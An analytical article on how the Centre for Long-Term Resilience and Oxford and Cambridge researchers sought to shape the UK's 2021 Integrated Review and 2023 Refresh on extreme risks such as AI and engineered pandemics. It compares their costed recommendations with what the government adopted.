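# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the UK's Integrated Review, 2021 and 2023

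## The 2021 Integrated Review and the case made for extreme risks before it

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a think tank in Whitehall, London, that wants governments to prepare for extreme risks, above all those from artificial intelligence (AI) and biology. The UK government set out its security, defence, development and foreign policy in the Integrated Review in March 2021, and updated it in March 2023 with the Refresh. In June 2021, eleven weeks after the original review, CLTR published *Future Proof*, by Ord, Mercer and colleagues, which contains its requests to government. *Future Proof* therefore cannot have shaped the 2021 review, and any influence CLTR had on that review came through something that CLTR or the people around it put to government earlier.

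### CLTR and its academic associates

Angus Mercer, a lawyer by training, co-founded CLTR and became its chief executive. He had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, where he also advised on policy and wrote speeches in the Secretary of State's office. Sophie Dannreuther served as CLTR's director. CLTR's registered company name appears to be Alpenglow Group Limited. On an undated page of its website, CLTR says it started "five years ago". The page mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so CLTR was founded no earlier than late 2017.

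CLTR says its purpose is to respond to government's permanent habit of letting urgent business crowd out important business. It offers officials policy advice and what it calls "extra hands". It lists among its influences the academic study of global catastrophic and existential risk, risk management in private firms, and some ideas from effective altruism, a movement that looks for problems that are important, neglected and tractable. Sophie Rose, its senior biosecurity policy adviser, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Engineering biology* (2024) inquiry that CLTR had three policy teams, on biosecurity, AI and risk management.

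The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge both have close ties to CLTR. Mercer and Dannreuther held research affiliations at the Cambridge institute. Toby Ord, a senior research fellow at the Oxford institute, wrote *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival. He later co-wrote *Future Proof* with Mercer, Dannreuther and eight others, including Sam Hilton and Haydn Belfield, who worked with the Cambridge institute. But Ord and Hilton signed as university researchers when they wrote to Parliament before the review came out, so it would be a mistake to count their evidence as CLTR's.

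### The review and the government's list of risks

UK governments have reviewed national strategy roughly every five years since 2010. Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced the next review on 26 February 2020, and the pandemic delayed its publication until 16 March 2021. The historian Hew Strachan's *Global Britain in a competitive age* (2021) traces this sequence and shows that governments were already splitting the results across several papers in 2010. The main 2021 text, the UK Government's *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (2021), contains the Prime Minister's vision for 2030, an assessment of global trends, and a "Strategic Framework" with four objectives to 2025, covering science and technology, the international order, security and defence, and resilience.

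An integrated review sets direction, and other documents give the detail. The Ministry of Defence published a Defence Command Paper a week after the 2021 review. The government also promised strategies on resilience, cyber power, space, international development and the defence industry. The Treasury allocates the money through separate spending reviews, and the 2020 one had already funded some of the measures.

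CLTR defines extreme risks as high-impact threats with global reach. Its examples include pandemics, whether natural or engineered with AI, major accidents caused by AI in critical infrastructure, and the handover of important decisions to AI systems. Nuclear weapons and extreme climate change also meet the definition, though CLTR does not currently work on them. In evidence to the House of Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk instead proposed classifying such risks by the critical systems they affect, how they spread, and the failures of prevention and mitigation behind them.

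The government keeps its own classified list of the most serious risks to the UK and its interests overseas, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which assesses the likelihood and impact of each. The National Risk Register is the public version, and the edition in force when the review appeared dated from December 2020. In evidence to a parliamentary committee on behalf of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Future of Humanity Institute, Hilton, Ord and Belfield explained how the process worked. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit in the Cabinet Office, led it, and a department was responsible for each risk. The assessment covered acute risks (time-bound events such as a flood or an outbreak) that had a reasonable likelihood of occurring within two years. Officials represented each risk with a "reasonable worst case scenario".

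### Evidence to government before March 2021

The government opened a public call for evidence on 13 August 2020 and received more than 450 submissions. A limited search found none from CLTR, under that name or as Alpenglow. This is weak evidence that CLTR sent nothing, because the review's evidence annex gives only the types of organisation that responded, not their names.

Nick Bostrom (2020), of the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the one submission found from CLTR's academic neighbours. *Integrated Review*, written on 1 September, covers only biological threats. Bostrom wanted the National Health Service to pioneer clinical metagenomics and use it nationwide within five years. The technique sequences all the genetic material in a patient's sample, so it can detect a pathogen that nobody has thought to test for. He thought plans written for influenza alone were too narrow, and asked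 for a pandemic plan that officials could adapt to many scenarios. He also asked for a national register of laboratory accidents and near-misses, compulsory screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences, and a "Biosecurity Leadership Council" to bring together government, academia and industry. He thought biological weapons deserved the same diplomatic and security effort as nuclear ones. A Biosecurity Leadership Council existed by April 2024, apparently with Rose of CLTR as a member, though the shared name does not prove that the idea came from Bostrom's submission.

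The evidence by Hilton, Ord and Belfield went to a committee examining the UK's readiness for future outbreaks. It treats the 2017 National Risk Register as the latest, so they must have written it before December 2020. Their starting point was an embarrassing number. In 2017 the government had estimated that an emerging infectious disease might cause "up to 100 fatalities". They interviewed current and former civil servants, compared the NSRA with practice in industry and in other countries, and concluded that the error came from the method:

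- The two-year horizon removed any danger that was very unlikely soon but likely later.
- Officials left out anything rarer than a one-in-100,000-year event, even if it could kill millions.
- They judged likelihood mainly from past events of a similar kind. For emerging disease this seems to have meant SARS in 2002 and Ebola in 2013, with older and deadlier epidemics left aside.
- The "reasonable worst case" was a scenario that government could plan for, which is different from the worst that could happen.

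On the last point they quoted the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, who recalled that a transmissible bird flu killing 60% of those infected was felt to be the worst case but "almost unpreparable for", and that planners used the Spanish flu as their example instead. This was a problem because officials then compared risks using these milder scenarios.

Hilton, Ord and Belfield also found that once a risk was on the list, no mechanism across government checked that the responsible department had an adequate plan for it. They proposed an independent Chief Risk Officer, with a unit that would assess risks free of political pressure, help departments plan, and hold ministers to account for the results. They acknowledged that the UK did reasonably well by the standards of other states. In separate evidence to the Lords committee, possibly given after the review, Hilton called the UK's process very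 good compared with other countries'. The three wanted government to use outside experts more, and pointed to their own two institutes as places to find them. Their 2020 critique also rests largely on interviews that outsiders cannot check. But the case against the two-year window and the probability threshold does not depend on those interviews, because both are plain features of the method.

Ord's own submission to the Lords committee, *Three lines of defence*, addressed the coming review most directly. Ord argued that the Covid-19 response, civil service reform and the "upcoming publication of the Integrated Review" together gave government an excellent opportunity to change how it managed extreme risks. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century, one from which humanity could not recover, at about one in six. Most of that risk came from unaligned AI, at one in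 ten, and engineered pandemics, at one in thirty. He put climate change and nuclear war at one in a thousand each. Ord called these rough personal estimates and said other experts would differ, and a reader can reject them and still think the administrative proposal sound.

The proposal used a model from industry that separates the people who own a risk from those who oversee its management and those who audit it. Eight small units inside departments would own the risks. A new Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks would oversee them, and an independent institute of 13 staff outside government would do the auditing. The AI unit would have had three civil servants in the business department, at about £260,000 a year, to track progress in AI research and bring technical expertise into government. The biological unit would have had six staff and a budget of £514,000, and its possible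 projects included DNA screening. Ord also wanted the defence unit to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. He estimated that the scheme would cost £8.26 million a year, roughly half for staff and half as a fund for first measures. He reported that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million.

Ord credited the costed recommendations to experts at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes. The Oxford institute also issued the proposal in its own series, as *Extreme Risks Working Paper 2021-1* (2021). Ord's section on the flaws of the NSRA consists of excerpts from a paper by Hilton and Caroline Baylon, also of Cambridge, and repeats the "up to 100 fatalities" example. These submissions are therefore better read as versions of one group's argument than as independent support for it.

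Of the texts described here, only Bostrom's was addressed to the officials running the review. The Lords committee scrutinises government but does not help draft its strategy, and it did not report until after the review had appeared. Ord has also advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office, so his views may have reached officials that way, but nothing in the published evidence shows that they affected the review.

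### What the government wrote

The UK Government described a wide consultation in the annex on evidence. Senior officials held more than 100 meetings with over 20 countries. They heard from academics and experts at more than 30 institutions, made a "virtual tour" of established think tanks and new research bodies, and commissioned two reviews of expert opinion with input from 45 academics and practitioners. Other groups red-teamed the draft, challenging its assumptions from the standpoint of allies and adversaries. The annex does not name CLTR or the Oxford or Cambridge institute, but it names almost no outside participants, so little can be inferred from their absence.

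One of the review's four objectives was resilience, which the government described as the ability to anticipate, prevent, prepare for, respond to and recover from risks. Ministers promised to start work in 2021 on a national resilience strategy covering threats and hazards together, whether malicious or accidental, acute or chronic, "including low-probability, catastrophic-impact events". They accepted that natural hazards could disrupt the country as badly as hostile states. They also planned regular exercises, more equipment and skills useful in many kinds of emergency, and possibly a civilian reserve to call on in a crisis. A new Situation Centre in the Cabinet Office would give decision-makers live data and rapid analysis. The 2020 spending review had already set aside £9.3 million for the centre and the existing crisis rooms.

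The phrase about catastrophic events is the closest the government came to the language of Ord and his colleagues, but it only described the scope of a strategy not yet written. The government dealt with the NSRA separately, disclosing that a review of the methodology was already under way. That review would address "all aspects" of the method, but the government specified only interdependencies and cascading and compound risks, meaning risks that set off or worsen one another. Hilton, Ord and Belfield had listed compound risks among possible minor improvements. Their main complaints, about the two-year horizon and the exclusion of improbable events, do not appear, and neither does a Chief Risk Officer or a deputy adviser for extreme risks. Instead, the existing National Security Adviser would review the national security system as a whole.

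The government defined biosecurity broadly to include natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks on people, animals or plants. It called another novel pandemic "a realistic possibility" and judged it likely that a terrorist group would carry out a successful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by 2030. Its commitments focused more on natural disease and included better surveillance, a review of the national stockpile of protective and medical supplies, reform of the World Health Organization, and an effort to cut the time needed to develop and deploy a vaccine to 100 days. On who in government should be responsible for biosecurity, ministers pointed to an "ongoing review" that would inform a revised biosecurity strategy and possible changes to departments. To counter deliberate misuse, they offered an existing programme to keep biological agents from terrorists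 and stronger controls on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The Integrated Review does not include Bostrom's specific requests on DNA orders, laboratory accidents and clinical metagenomics. It presents engineering biology, the design of biological systems on engineering principles, as an industry in which the UK should compete.

The review treats AI similarly. The science and technology chapter includes it as a case study of national strength, citing a partnership of nearly £1 billion between government, industry and academia, fellowships to attract talent, and growing use in defence and intelligence. By 2030 the UK was to have "a leading edge in critical areas such as artificial intelligence". The chapter says the government was reviewing its AI needs for the next decade to stay ahead of competitors, but it does not promise a national AI strategy. The defence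 chapter includes a promised Defence AI strategy and a new centre to speed up the armed forces' adoption of AI.

The Integrated Review does not name AI itself as a risk. The government's worries about technology in general included disinformation, surveillance, the effect of automation on jobs, and new military technologies that might unsettle relations between nuclear powers. It also wanted to help set international rules for emerging technology, and it listed ethics and regulation among the subjects for cooperation on AI. These concerns are about how people and states will use the technology. The review does not mention the possibility that worried Ord most, an AI system whose aims conflict with those of humanity, and its pages on nuclear weapons do not discuss keeping AI out of command systems. The government did describe one pair of dangers in almost existential terms, writing that climate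 change and biodiversity loss could, if left unchecked, "threaten the future of humanity". Ord's estimates would have put AI and engineered pathogens well ahead of both.

### Intentions and delivery

Strachan judged the review to be aspirational and light on specific policies and their delivery. He complained that the government listed options without ranking them and left the hard decisions to later strategies, while taking on commitments that it had neither the equipment nor the money to meet. The government had made some important decisions earlier and outside the process, such as merging the Department for International Development into the Foreign Office in 2020. Most of his argument concerns the armed forces and the "tilt" towards the Indo-Pacific, but he also observed that earlier security strategies had consistently placed a pandemic in the top tier of risks, and Covid-19 caught the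 country unprepared anyway. He thought this undermined the apparent usefulness of the risk register. A better list of risks was a large part of what Hilton, Ord and Belfield wanted, but Strachan's observation suggests that it would not have been enough without their other demand, that somebody check the plans.

Strachan partly answered his own criticism. He found the 2021 review much more explicit about strategy than the 2010 and 2015 reviews, and more willing to name adversaries. The UK Government had also said that the review was not meant to describe everything it would do. The framework was to provide "handrails" for later policy and show where further strategies were needed, and departments would report to ministers on their progress against agreed outcomes. That is a reasonable defence of a document of this kind, and the Situation Centre at least had a budget. The defence is less persuasive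 on biosecurity, where the central commitment, a year into a pandemic, was to finish a review of who was in charge. But the deferral left room for outside advice. In spring 2021 ministers had yet to write the resilience strategy or revise the biosecurity strategy, and officials were still working on the method behind the NSRA.

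## Future Proof: what CLTR asked for after the 2021 review

CLTR published *Future Proof* on 2 June 2021 in response to the 2021 review. In it, Ord and colleagues quoted the government's promise of a resilience strategy covering improbable but catastrophic events. They said the next step was to work out how officials would build extreme risks into that strategy, and into the AI strategy and biosecurity review that they also expected. They wanted action within 12 months and, where they could, estimated costs for the coming Comprehensive Spending Review, in which the Treasury would set departments' budgets.

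### Praise and complaints

Ord and colleagues were generous about the 2021 review. They took the phrase about catastrophic events to mean that such risks would be central to national resilience, which is more than the government had promised. They concluded that resilience was now a top national priority. They praised ministers for making red-teaming a "reform priority" and for using it on their own draft, and they welcomed the new Situation Centre and the work on the NSRA's methodology. They also liked the review's ten-year outlook and public consultation. They wanted a law requiring every new government to set out a long-term strategy in the same way, with a named minister and a select committee to oversee delivery.

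*Future Proof* called the review "surprisingly light on AI". It also found it "striking and disappointing" that the government barely mentioned laboratory accidents and bioweapons while giving far more space to nuclear weapons. It considered pandemics caused by people a greater worry for this century than natural ones. The second criticism applies more to the review's biosecurity commitments than to its definition of biosecurity, which did cover accidents and attacks.

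### The 19 recommendations and their cost

Ord and colleagues concentrated on biosecurity and AI because they thought policymakers already paid much more attention to climate change and nuclear weapons. They added recommendations on risk management and research that would apply to any extreme risk. They also rated the government's attention to each area, from green (extensive) to red (almost none). Biosecurity got the worst rating, amber to red. AI and risk management were amber, and research was green to amber.

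| Area | Recommendation | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | One body responsible for preparing for all biological threats | £1m |
| | Prize for clinical metagenomics | £3m, once |
| | Biosecurity Leadership Council and a liaison officer | £1m |
| | Screening of all DNA orders and regulation of synthesis machines | Not given |
| AI | Tracking of AI progress | £0.6m |
| | Scheme to bring technical experts into government | £1.5m |
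| | No AI in nuclear command | Not given |
| | Lifetime stress-testing of computer and AI systems | £0.2m |
| | New definition of lethal autonomous weapons | Not given |
| Risk management | NSRA reform, three lines of defence and a Chief Risk Officer | £8.3m |
| | International leadership on extreme risks | Not given |
| | Permanent red team | £0.8m |
| | Lower discount rate and fairness between generations | Not given |
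| | Defence Software Safety Authority | £5m |
| | Study of the electrical grid's resilience | Not given |
| Research | Computing for AI safety and socially beneficial uses | £35m |
| | AI safety research | Not given |
| | Applied biosecurity research | Not given |
| | Long-term forecasting and planning | Not given |

The annual costs add up to about £53.4 million, and the prize would cost a one-off £3 million. Computing makes up almost two-thirds of the annual total. Nine recommendations have no stated cost. Some, such as the new weapons definition, are changes to rules or policy that would need little money. But the grid study and the three research programmes would need funding, so the full package would cost more than £53.4 million.

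The total also seems to count about £4 million twice. The £8.3 million for risk management comes from Ord's *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk Management* (2021), the working paper version of the scheme he had put to the Lords. That sum included a fund for first measures, nearly all of which appear again in *Future Proof* with separate costs, including AI tracking, technical experts, the biosecurity liaison officer, stress-testing and the red team. The estimate for the defence software regulator also rose from £538,000 a year in the working paper, enough for six officials, to £5 million in *Future Proof*, which does not explain the increase.

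Neither problem affects Future Proof's main argument about money, that tens of millions of pounds is very little compared with the cost of Covid-19. The report put that cost at over £300 billion in 2020, based on the rise in the forecast government deficit. The comparison shows that the measures would be worth buying if they reduced the chance of another such disaster even slightly, but not that they would reduce it.

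On biosecurity, Ord and colleagues preferred a new national centre that would treat biological weapons as a security problem comparable to nuclear weapons. A parliamentary committee had recommended a centre in December 2020, but the government had not accepted the idea. Ord and colleagues would also have accepted the new UK Health Security Agency doing the work, provided that somebody was responsible for accidents and attacks as well as natural outbreaks. The metagenomics prize, a smaller request than Bostrom's national rollout, would go to the first group to build software that turned raw sequencing data into results a doctor might use. They put the cost of testing a sample at about £100 and thought metagenomics would have immediately identified Covid-19 as a new relative of SARS.

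*Future Proof* proposed stricter DNA screening than was usual in the industry. Companies that make DNA to order would have to check each order for dangerous sequences under newer guidelines from the Secure DNA Project, and the same rules would apply to imports. If self-regulation left gaps, the UK would press for regulation at home and abroad.

Future Proof recommended changes to discounting in the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to judging whether a policy is worth its cost. The Treasury reduces the value of future costs and benefits by 3.5% a year, so £100 of benefit in 30 years counts as about £36 today. Part of that rate reflects a preference for having things sooner, and Future Proof recommended setting that part to zero. It also asked the Treasury to acknowledge that its formula does not work for disasters large enough to shrink the economy. These changes would make prevention look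 like better value in every department, but they would also favour many long-term projects unrelated to extreme risks.

### The three lines of defence

The largest proposal for reorganising government was Ord's three lines of defence, which separates owning, overseeing and auditing a risk. *The Orange Book* (2021), the government's guide to risk management, already applied a version of the model within single organisations and left the auditing to their internal auditors. Alex Chisholm, the senior official in the Cabinet Office, told the Public Accounts Committee's *Government preparedness for COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) inquiry that his department and others followed this approach. CLTR wanted to apply the model to government as a whole and put the auditors outside it.

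Under the proposal, officials would decide which department was best placed to manage each extreme risk. A Risk Ownership Unit of two to six civil servants in that department would then handle the risk day to day, and the minister would remain accountable for it.

An Office of Risk Management, headed by a Chief Risk Officer, would oversee the departments. The Chief Risk Officer could assign a risk to a minister, check that the department's plan was adequate and hold the minister to account for it. The office would also run regular vulnerability assessments that considered how well existing precautions worked and how fast a threat would develop, as well as how likely it was. In the working paper, Ord replaced the deputy adviser of the Lords version with a Chief Risk Officer, with a £120,000 salary and a staff of ten.

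Finally, a National Extreme Risks Institute would carry out its own assessments, attack departments' plans to find weaknesses, and point out risks that no minister was clearly responsible for. It would answer to Parliament, and its staff would have security clearance to read confidential material. Ord and colleagues wanted to fund it from an endowment so that a later government could not easily cut its budget.

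The electrical grid was one of their examples. A Grid Risk Unit in the business department would work to protect the network from severe weather, solar storms, electromagnetic pulses and cyberattacks. Ord gave it two officials, at £182,000 a year. Its first project would be the grid study in the table, which would set out a timetable and the resources needed for measures such as small local grids that could keep running through a long blackout. One policy official in the Office of Risk Management, who would also cover international work, would follow the unit's progress. If the plan was poor, the Chief Risk Officer could raise this with the business secretary. The institute's single grid expert would independently review the plan and send recommendations to the Chief Risk Officer, whose office would be responsible for implementing them.

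The example also shows a weakness in the design. Ord's working paper allowed the grid unit to sit in the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, and both papers suggested creating the Office of Risk Management from the same secretariat. The unit and its overseers would then be colleagues, which would defeat the purpose of separating them. *Future Proof* avoids this by suggesting that the unit sit in the business department.

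Ord and colleagues anticipated the objection that their structure would create a separate risk bureaucracy that other officials could ignore. They replied that the problem was "less one of coordination, and more one of establishing clear accountability". With no single person responsible for risk management, officials would keep setting it aside for urgent business, and nobody would make the owners of risks plan for them. They also proposed an Oversight Committee to bring the three parts together, chaired by the head of the institute or by a parliamentarian. The parliamentarian seems the better choice, since the head of the institute would otherwise help supervise the system that the institute was supposed to audit. A cheaper alternative was to give the audit work to the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, but Ord and colleagues thought it would lack expertise in extreme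 risks.

Senior officials later used accountability as an argument against the Chief Risk Officer. In January 2022, after a Lords committee recommended such a post, Chisholm warned that departmental officials might come to see risk as somebody else's problem, as reported in Dunton's *Perm secs push back at proposals for government chief risk officer* (2022). He added that a bank's risks were mainly financial, whereas the National Risk Register covered about 130 kinds, too many for one person to be an authority on. Chris Wormald, his counterpart at the health department, doubted that anyone could do the job.

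The Public Accounts Committee thought the officials had misunderstood the role. According to Markson (2022), in *MPs renew call for government to create chief risk officer role*, the committee compared it to the chief medical and scientific officers, who advise and challenge departments without running them. It also observed that nobody in government had the job of checking that every department was prepared for risks affecting them all. This answers Chisholm's first point well, and *Future Proof* already left ministers responsible for their own risks. But Ord and colleagues also wanted the Chief Risk Officer to have "overall responsibility for risk management across Government", which goes beyond advice and gives the officials' worry some basis. The proposed office also looks small for that responsibility, since only five of its 11 staff would work on particular risks. The government had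 still not created the post in March 2023, as James Ginns of CLTR told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *UK Resilience* (2023) inquiry.

### The requests on AI

Ord and colleagues divided the dangers of AI into misuse, accidents and structural risks. Misuse included faking videos to disrupt politics. Accidents happened when a system behaved in ways its makers did not intend, and would become more serious as AI spread into vehicles and energy networks. Structural risks were slower changes, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power in a few companies and states. Ord and colleagues also warned that an AI system with human-level intelligence would be an extreme risk if its aims did not match human values. They credited the government with being active on AI, but thought it worried mostly about bias, transparency and accountability and spent very little on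 the other dangers.

Future Proof called for the government to measure AI progress itself so that regulation would not always lag behind. A new body could do this, or ministers could expand the monitoring already done by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body. In the working paper, Ord budgeted for six experts, who would track indicators such as where AI researchers were going, who had access to computing power and how fast businesses were adopting the technology.

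Ord and colleagues proposed a British version of TechCongress, an American scheme that places technologists with legislators. The British scheme would place technical experts in Parliament and the civil service. They also wanted departments such as defence and the Home Office to create permanent posts for people who could judge whether an AI system was safe to use in policing, finance or infrastructure. They suggested that existing civil servants could train in machine learning, much as the Treasury already paid for some to study economics.

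On nuclear weapons, Future Proof asked the Ministry of Defence to work out how the UK could credibly promise to keep AI out of its nuclear command, control and communications systems, and then to make that promise. The UK would then seek an international agreement on the same terms. Citing the history of near misses, the report argued that automation would make an accidental launch more likely without enough benefit to justify it. It also asked the UK to renounce cyber operations, including spying, against the nuclear command systems of countries that had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government would find this much harder to promise, because those countries include Russia and China. The report did not discuss what intelligence the UK would lose.

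Stress-testing means trying to make a system fail before an enemy or an accident does. Ord and colleagues wanted to test AI and other computer systems during development, training and early use, at regular intervals afterwards, and before retirement. Friendly hackers would attack the software and hardware and try to trick the staff, and the armed forces would include similar attacks in their exercises. The testers would need an incentive to report problems, since developers have reasons to play them down. The budget of £200,000 would pay for only two officials, so it could cover the start of such a programme but not regular tests of every important system.

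The remaining AI request was for the Ministry of Defence to change its definition of an autonomous weapon. Under the existing definition, a weapon had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and able to choose a course of action without human oversight. Ord and colleagues said this required something close to human intelligence, and that no weapon in development anywhere would qualify. A government using this definition could discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations without discussing any that were likely to exist soon. Future Proof did not draft a replacement, but asked for one similar to other governments' definitions.

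The research recommendations would support this work. Many advances in machine learning depended on computing power that universities and charities could not afford, so the £35 million would provide it free or at a discount. Safety researchers could use it, as could people working on medical diagnosis or cutting carbon emissions. Ord and colleagues also asked for more money for safety research on alignment (getting a system to learn the aims its makers intend), robustness (making it behave well in unfamiliar or hostile conditions), interpretability (understanding how it reaches its results) and assurance (showing that it is reliable enough for high-stakes uses). *Boosting R&D spending on extreme risks will make Britain safer* (Belfield and Stokes, 2021), a comment piece for the launch, cited Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year on reducing existential risk.

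### What was new

Several of the recommendations extended plans that ministers already had. The 2021 review had made red-teaming a priority, and CLTR proposed a permanent team to rehearse events such as a major cyberattack, the loss of a large cloud provider or the release of a virus. Officials were already revising the NSRA's methodology, and CLTR told them which faults to correct. Ministers had also said they were reviewing who should be responsible for biosecurity, so CLTR's request for a single body was partly a response to that review. Later government action on any of these subjects could have happened without *Future Proof*.

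The 2021 review contained no equivalent of the Chief Risk Officer, the independent institute, the promise on nuclear command, the computing fund or compulsory DNA screening. If these appeared in later policy, they would be better evidence of CLTR's influence, but CLTR was not the only possible source. Hilton, Ord and Belfield had already proposed a Chief Risk Officer to Parliament, and Bostrom had asked the review team for DNA screening. The United States was already studying a publicly funded computing resource, and a US commission had recommended a public commitment that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

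## The 2023 Refresh compared with what CLTR had asked for

CLTR pressed its case again in November 2022, this time before the government had finished writing the Refresh. It did so through the Foreign Affairs Committee's inquiry *Update to the UK's Integrated Review*, in which MPs considered what ministers should change in the 2021 review. The inquiry concentrated on China and on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so extreme risks were marginal to it. The committee stopped accepting evidence on 28 November and reported on 18 December.

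### CLTR's evidence and the committee's report

CLTR accepted that the government had to deal with the crises in front of it, but argued that it should not lose sight of improbable catastrophes. It summarised its four requests in *Update to the Integrated Review inquiry*:

- Keep the review's focus on resilience to extreme risks.
- Produce a comprehensive national resilience strategy and overhaul the way government manages risk.
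- Turn the review into a strategy that officials would adapt as conditions changed.
- Hold regular workshops for senior teams from different departments, run by outside facilitators.

None of the four was specifically about AI or biosecurity.

CLTR says that paragraph 7 of the Foreign Affairs Committee's report, *Refreshing our approach?* (2022), refers to its evidence and that paragraph 11 partly reflects it. The committee's recommendations overlap with CLTR's requests only in general terms. In its announcement, *The more reliant we are on others, the less resilient we are* (2022), the committee called for resilience to be central to the update and for a national resilience lead. *Foreign Affairs Committee publishes Integrated Review Update Report*, by techUK, a technology trade body that had also given evidence, has a fuller list that adds regular cross-government meetings on resilience.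 These resemble CLTR's workshops, but without the outside facilitators. The list includes nothing on extreme risks or a new system of risk management. The committee's chair, Alicia Kearns, cited the pandemic when explaining why resilience mattered, but she was mostly concerned about economic dependence on China.

Ministers had apparently already decided to appoint a resilience lead. Two days after the committee reported, *Government to create new head of resilience role* (Markson, 2022) described a new Cabinet Office post that would guide good practice and encourage departments to meet standards in their emergency planning. The post was part of the Resilience Framework, the strategy ministers had promised in 2021. In its May 2023 reply to the committee, the government cited the appointment of a Director of Resilience, presumably to this post, who would meet senior officials regularly. The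 Foreign Affairs Committee's *Government accepts almost all of FAC’s recommendations* (2023) welcomed this.

The government listed the committee's reports among its sources for the Refresh, along with intelligence assessments, reports by other parliamentary committees and talks with allies. According to Hansard's *Integrated Review Refresh Debate* (2023), the Foreign Secretary told MPs on 13 March that some of the committee's thinking was "woven into this report". He was answering the committee's chair and did not say which parts. The committee had written mainly about China and Europe.

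### What the government wrote in March 2023

The UK Government's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* (2023) is mostly a response to the war in Ukraine and to competition with China. Ministers used it to announce another £5 billion for defence over two years. They also made resilience one of four "pillars" of national strategy and called for a long-term campaign to deal with weaknesses that the pandemic and the war had exposed.

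By then officials had changed the NSRA in several of the ways its critics wanted. They now reviewed risks continuously instead of every two years. After a formal review by the Royal Academy of Engineering, they had also adopted longer timescales, several scenarios, a wider range of data and external challenge. The government did not say how much longer the timescales were, or whether officials still left out events below a certain probability.

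The new NSRA covered only acute risks. Officials were setting up a separate process for chronic risks, the lasting pressures that gradually weaken the economy, society or national security. The government gave disinformation as an example.

Ministers also promised to assess the country's vulnerabilities, the underlying weaknesses in its economy, society, technology, environment and infrastructure that expose it to crises or attacks. A cross-government exercise would identify them and recommend action, and a new resilience sub-committee of the National Security Council would then use the results to divide money between particular risks and general weaknesses. This approach suits extreme risks well because officials can find out whether laboratories and hospitals would cope with an engineered pandemic, even though nobody can estimate its probability with much confidence.

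On biosecurity, the government promised a new Biological Security Strategy covering significant biological risks "whether arising naturally or through accidental or deliberate release". This wording gave accidents and weapons equal standing with natural disease, as Ord and colleagues had wanted. But it described a future document, as the earlier promise of a resilience strategy had. The new commitments on human disease were mostly international, including work on pandemic agreements and on sharing outbreak information with the United States.

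The biggest change was on AI. The government cited ChatGPT and Google's Bard as evidence of what could be done with foundation models, which are large AI models, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. A new task force of experts from government and industry would report to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary and advise ministers directly. It would build "sovereign capability" in foundation models, so that the UK had its own expertise and systems. Its first jobs would include planning how to advance the country's AI capability and choosing investments that would benefit society and the economy. The government acknowledged that foundation models would have far-reaching implications for security, but did not ask the task force to test them for dangers or to do safety research.

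### How the requests in Future Proof fared

The table compares the main requests in *Future Proof* with the text of the Refresh.

| Request | What the Refresh contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NSRA reform | Rolling review, longer timescales, several scenarios and outside challenge, but nothing on very improbable events | Partly met |
| Regular vulnerability assessments | A first exercise across government | Partly met |
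| Three lines of defence | Nothing | Absent |
| Chief Risk Officer | Nothing | Absent |
| Independent institute for extreme risks | Nothing | Absent |
| Permanent red team | Red-teaming of the Refresh itself, but no permanent team | Partly met |
| One body responsible for all biological threats | A coming strategy for natural, accidental and deliberate threats, but no such body | Partly met |
| Biosecurity Leadership Council | Nothing | Absent |
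| Screening of all DNA orders | Nothing | Absent |
| Metagenomics prize | Nothing | Absent |
| AI tracking and technical experts in government | A task force to advise ministers on foundation models | Partly met |
| Stress-testing of AI systems | Nothing | Absent |
| No AI in nuclear command | Nothing | Absent |
| Computing and funding for AI safety research | Nothing | Absent |
| Lower discount rate | Nothing | Absent |

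The government met none of these requests in full, though it came close on NSRA reform. It made the most progress on understanding risks and the least on CLTR's central demand, outside checks on departments. A strategy like the Refresh leaves out a great deal, so the government may have addressed some of the missing requests elsewhere. The discount rate, for instance, was a matter for the Treasury.

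The head of resilience was the nearest thing to a Chief Risk Officer. As Markson reported, departments kept responsibility for their own risks, and the head's job of guiding them was much weaker than the role in *Future Proof*. Ministers evidently preferred to improve the arrangements they had. In a Lords debate in January 2023, recorded in Hansard as *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), a minister said the government was strengthening the lead department model, under which one department owns each risk. The minister also said the new sub-committee would let ministers concentrate on resilience. Its members would include people responsible for the risks under discussion, so it would fall well short of an independent audit.

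The Refresh came closer to what CLTR had asked for in its evidence to the committee. Resilience remained central, though extreme risks did not. The Resilience Framework provided a national strategy, but not the overhaul of risk management that CLTR wanted. The government also introduced a "strategic cycle", in which the National Security Council would monitor progress and use regular horizon-scanning to respond to new developments. This went some way towards the adaptable review CLTR had sought. CLTR had also asked for externally run workshops, but there were none.

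### CLTR's response

CLTR commented within days in its *Response to the ‘Integrated Review Refresh 2023’*. It praised the emphasis on resilience and vulnerabilities, the rolling NSRA, the longer timescales and the use of outside challenge. It repeated its request for the three lines of defence, a Chief Risk Officer and an independent institute, which it now called a National Resilience Institute. It also wanted the UK to press for an international forum on extreme global risks.

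CLTR's main complaint was that the government no longer mentioned "low-probability, catastrophic-impact events", as it had in 2021. Neither that phrase nor an equivalent appears in the Refresh. CLTR accepted that officials might cover such events under chronic risks, but pointed out that an extreme risk can also be acute. An engineered pandemic, for example, would begin as a sudden outbreak. The omission does not prove that the government had abandoned the subject. Since 2021, ministers had published the resilience strategy to which the phrase referred, and they said the Refresh continued most existing policy. But CLTR had specifically asked the committee to make sure the update kept this focus, and the final text did not.

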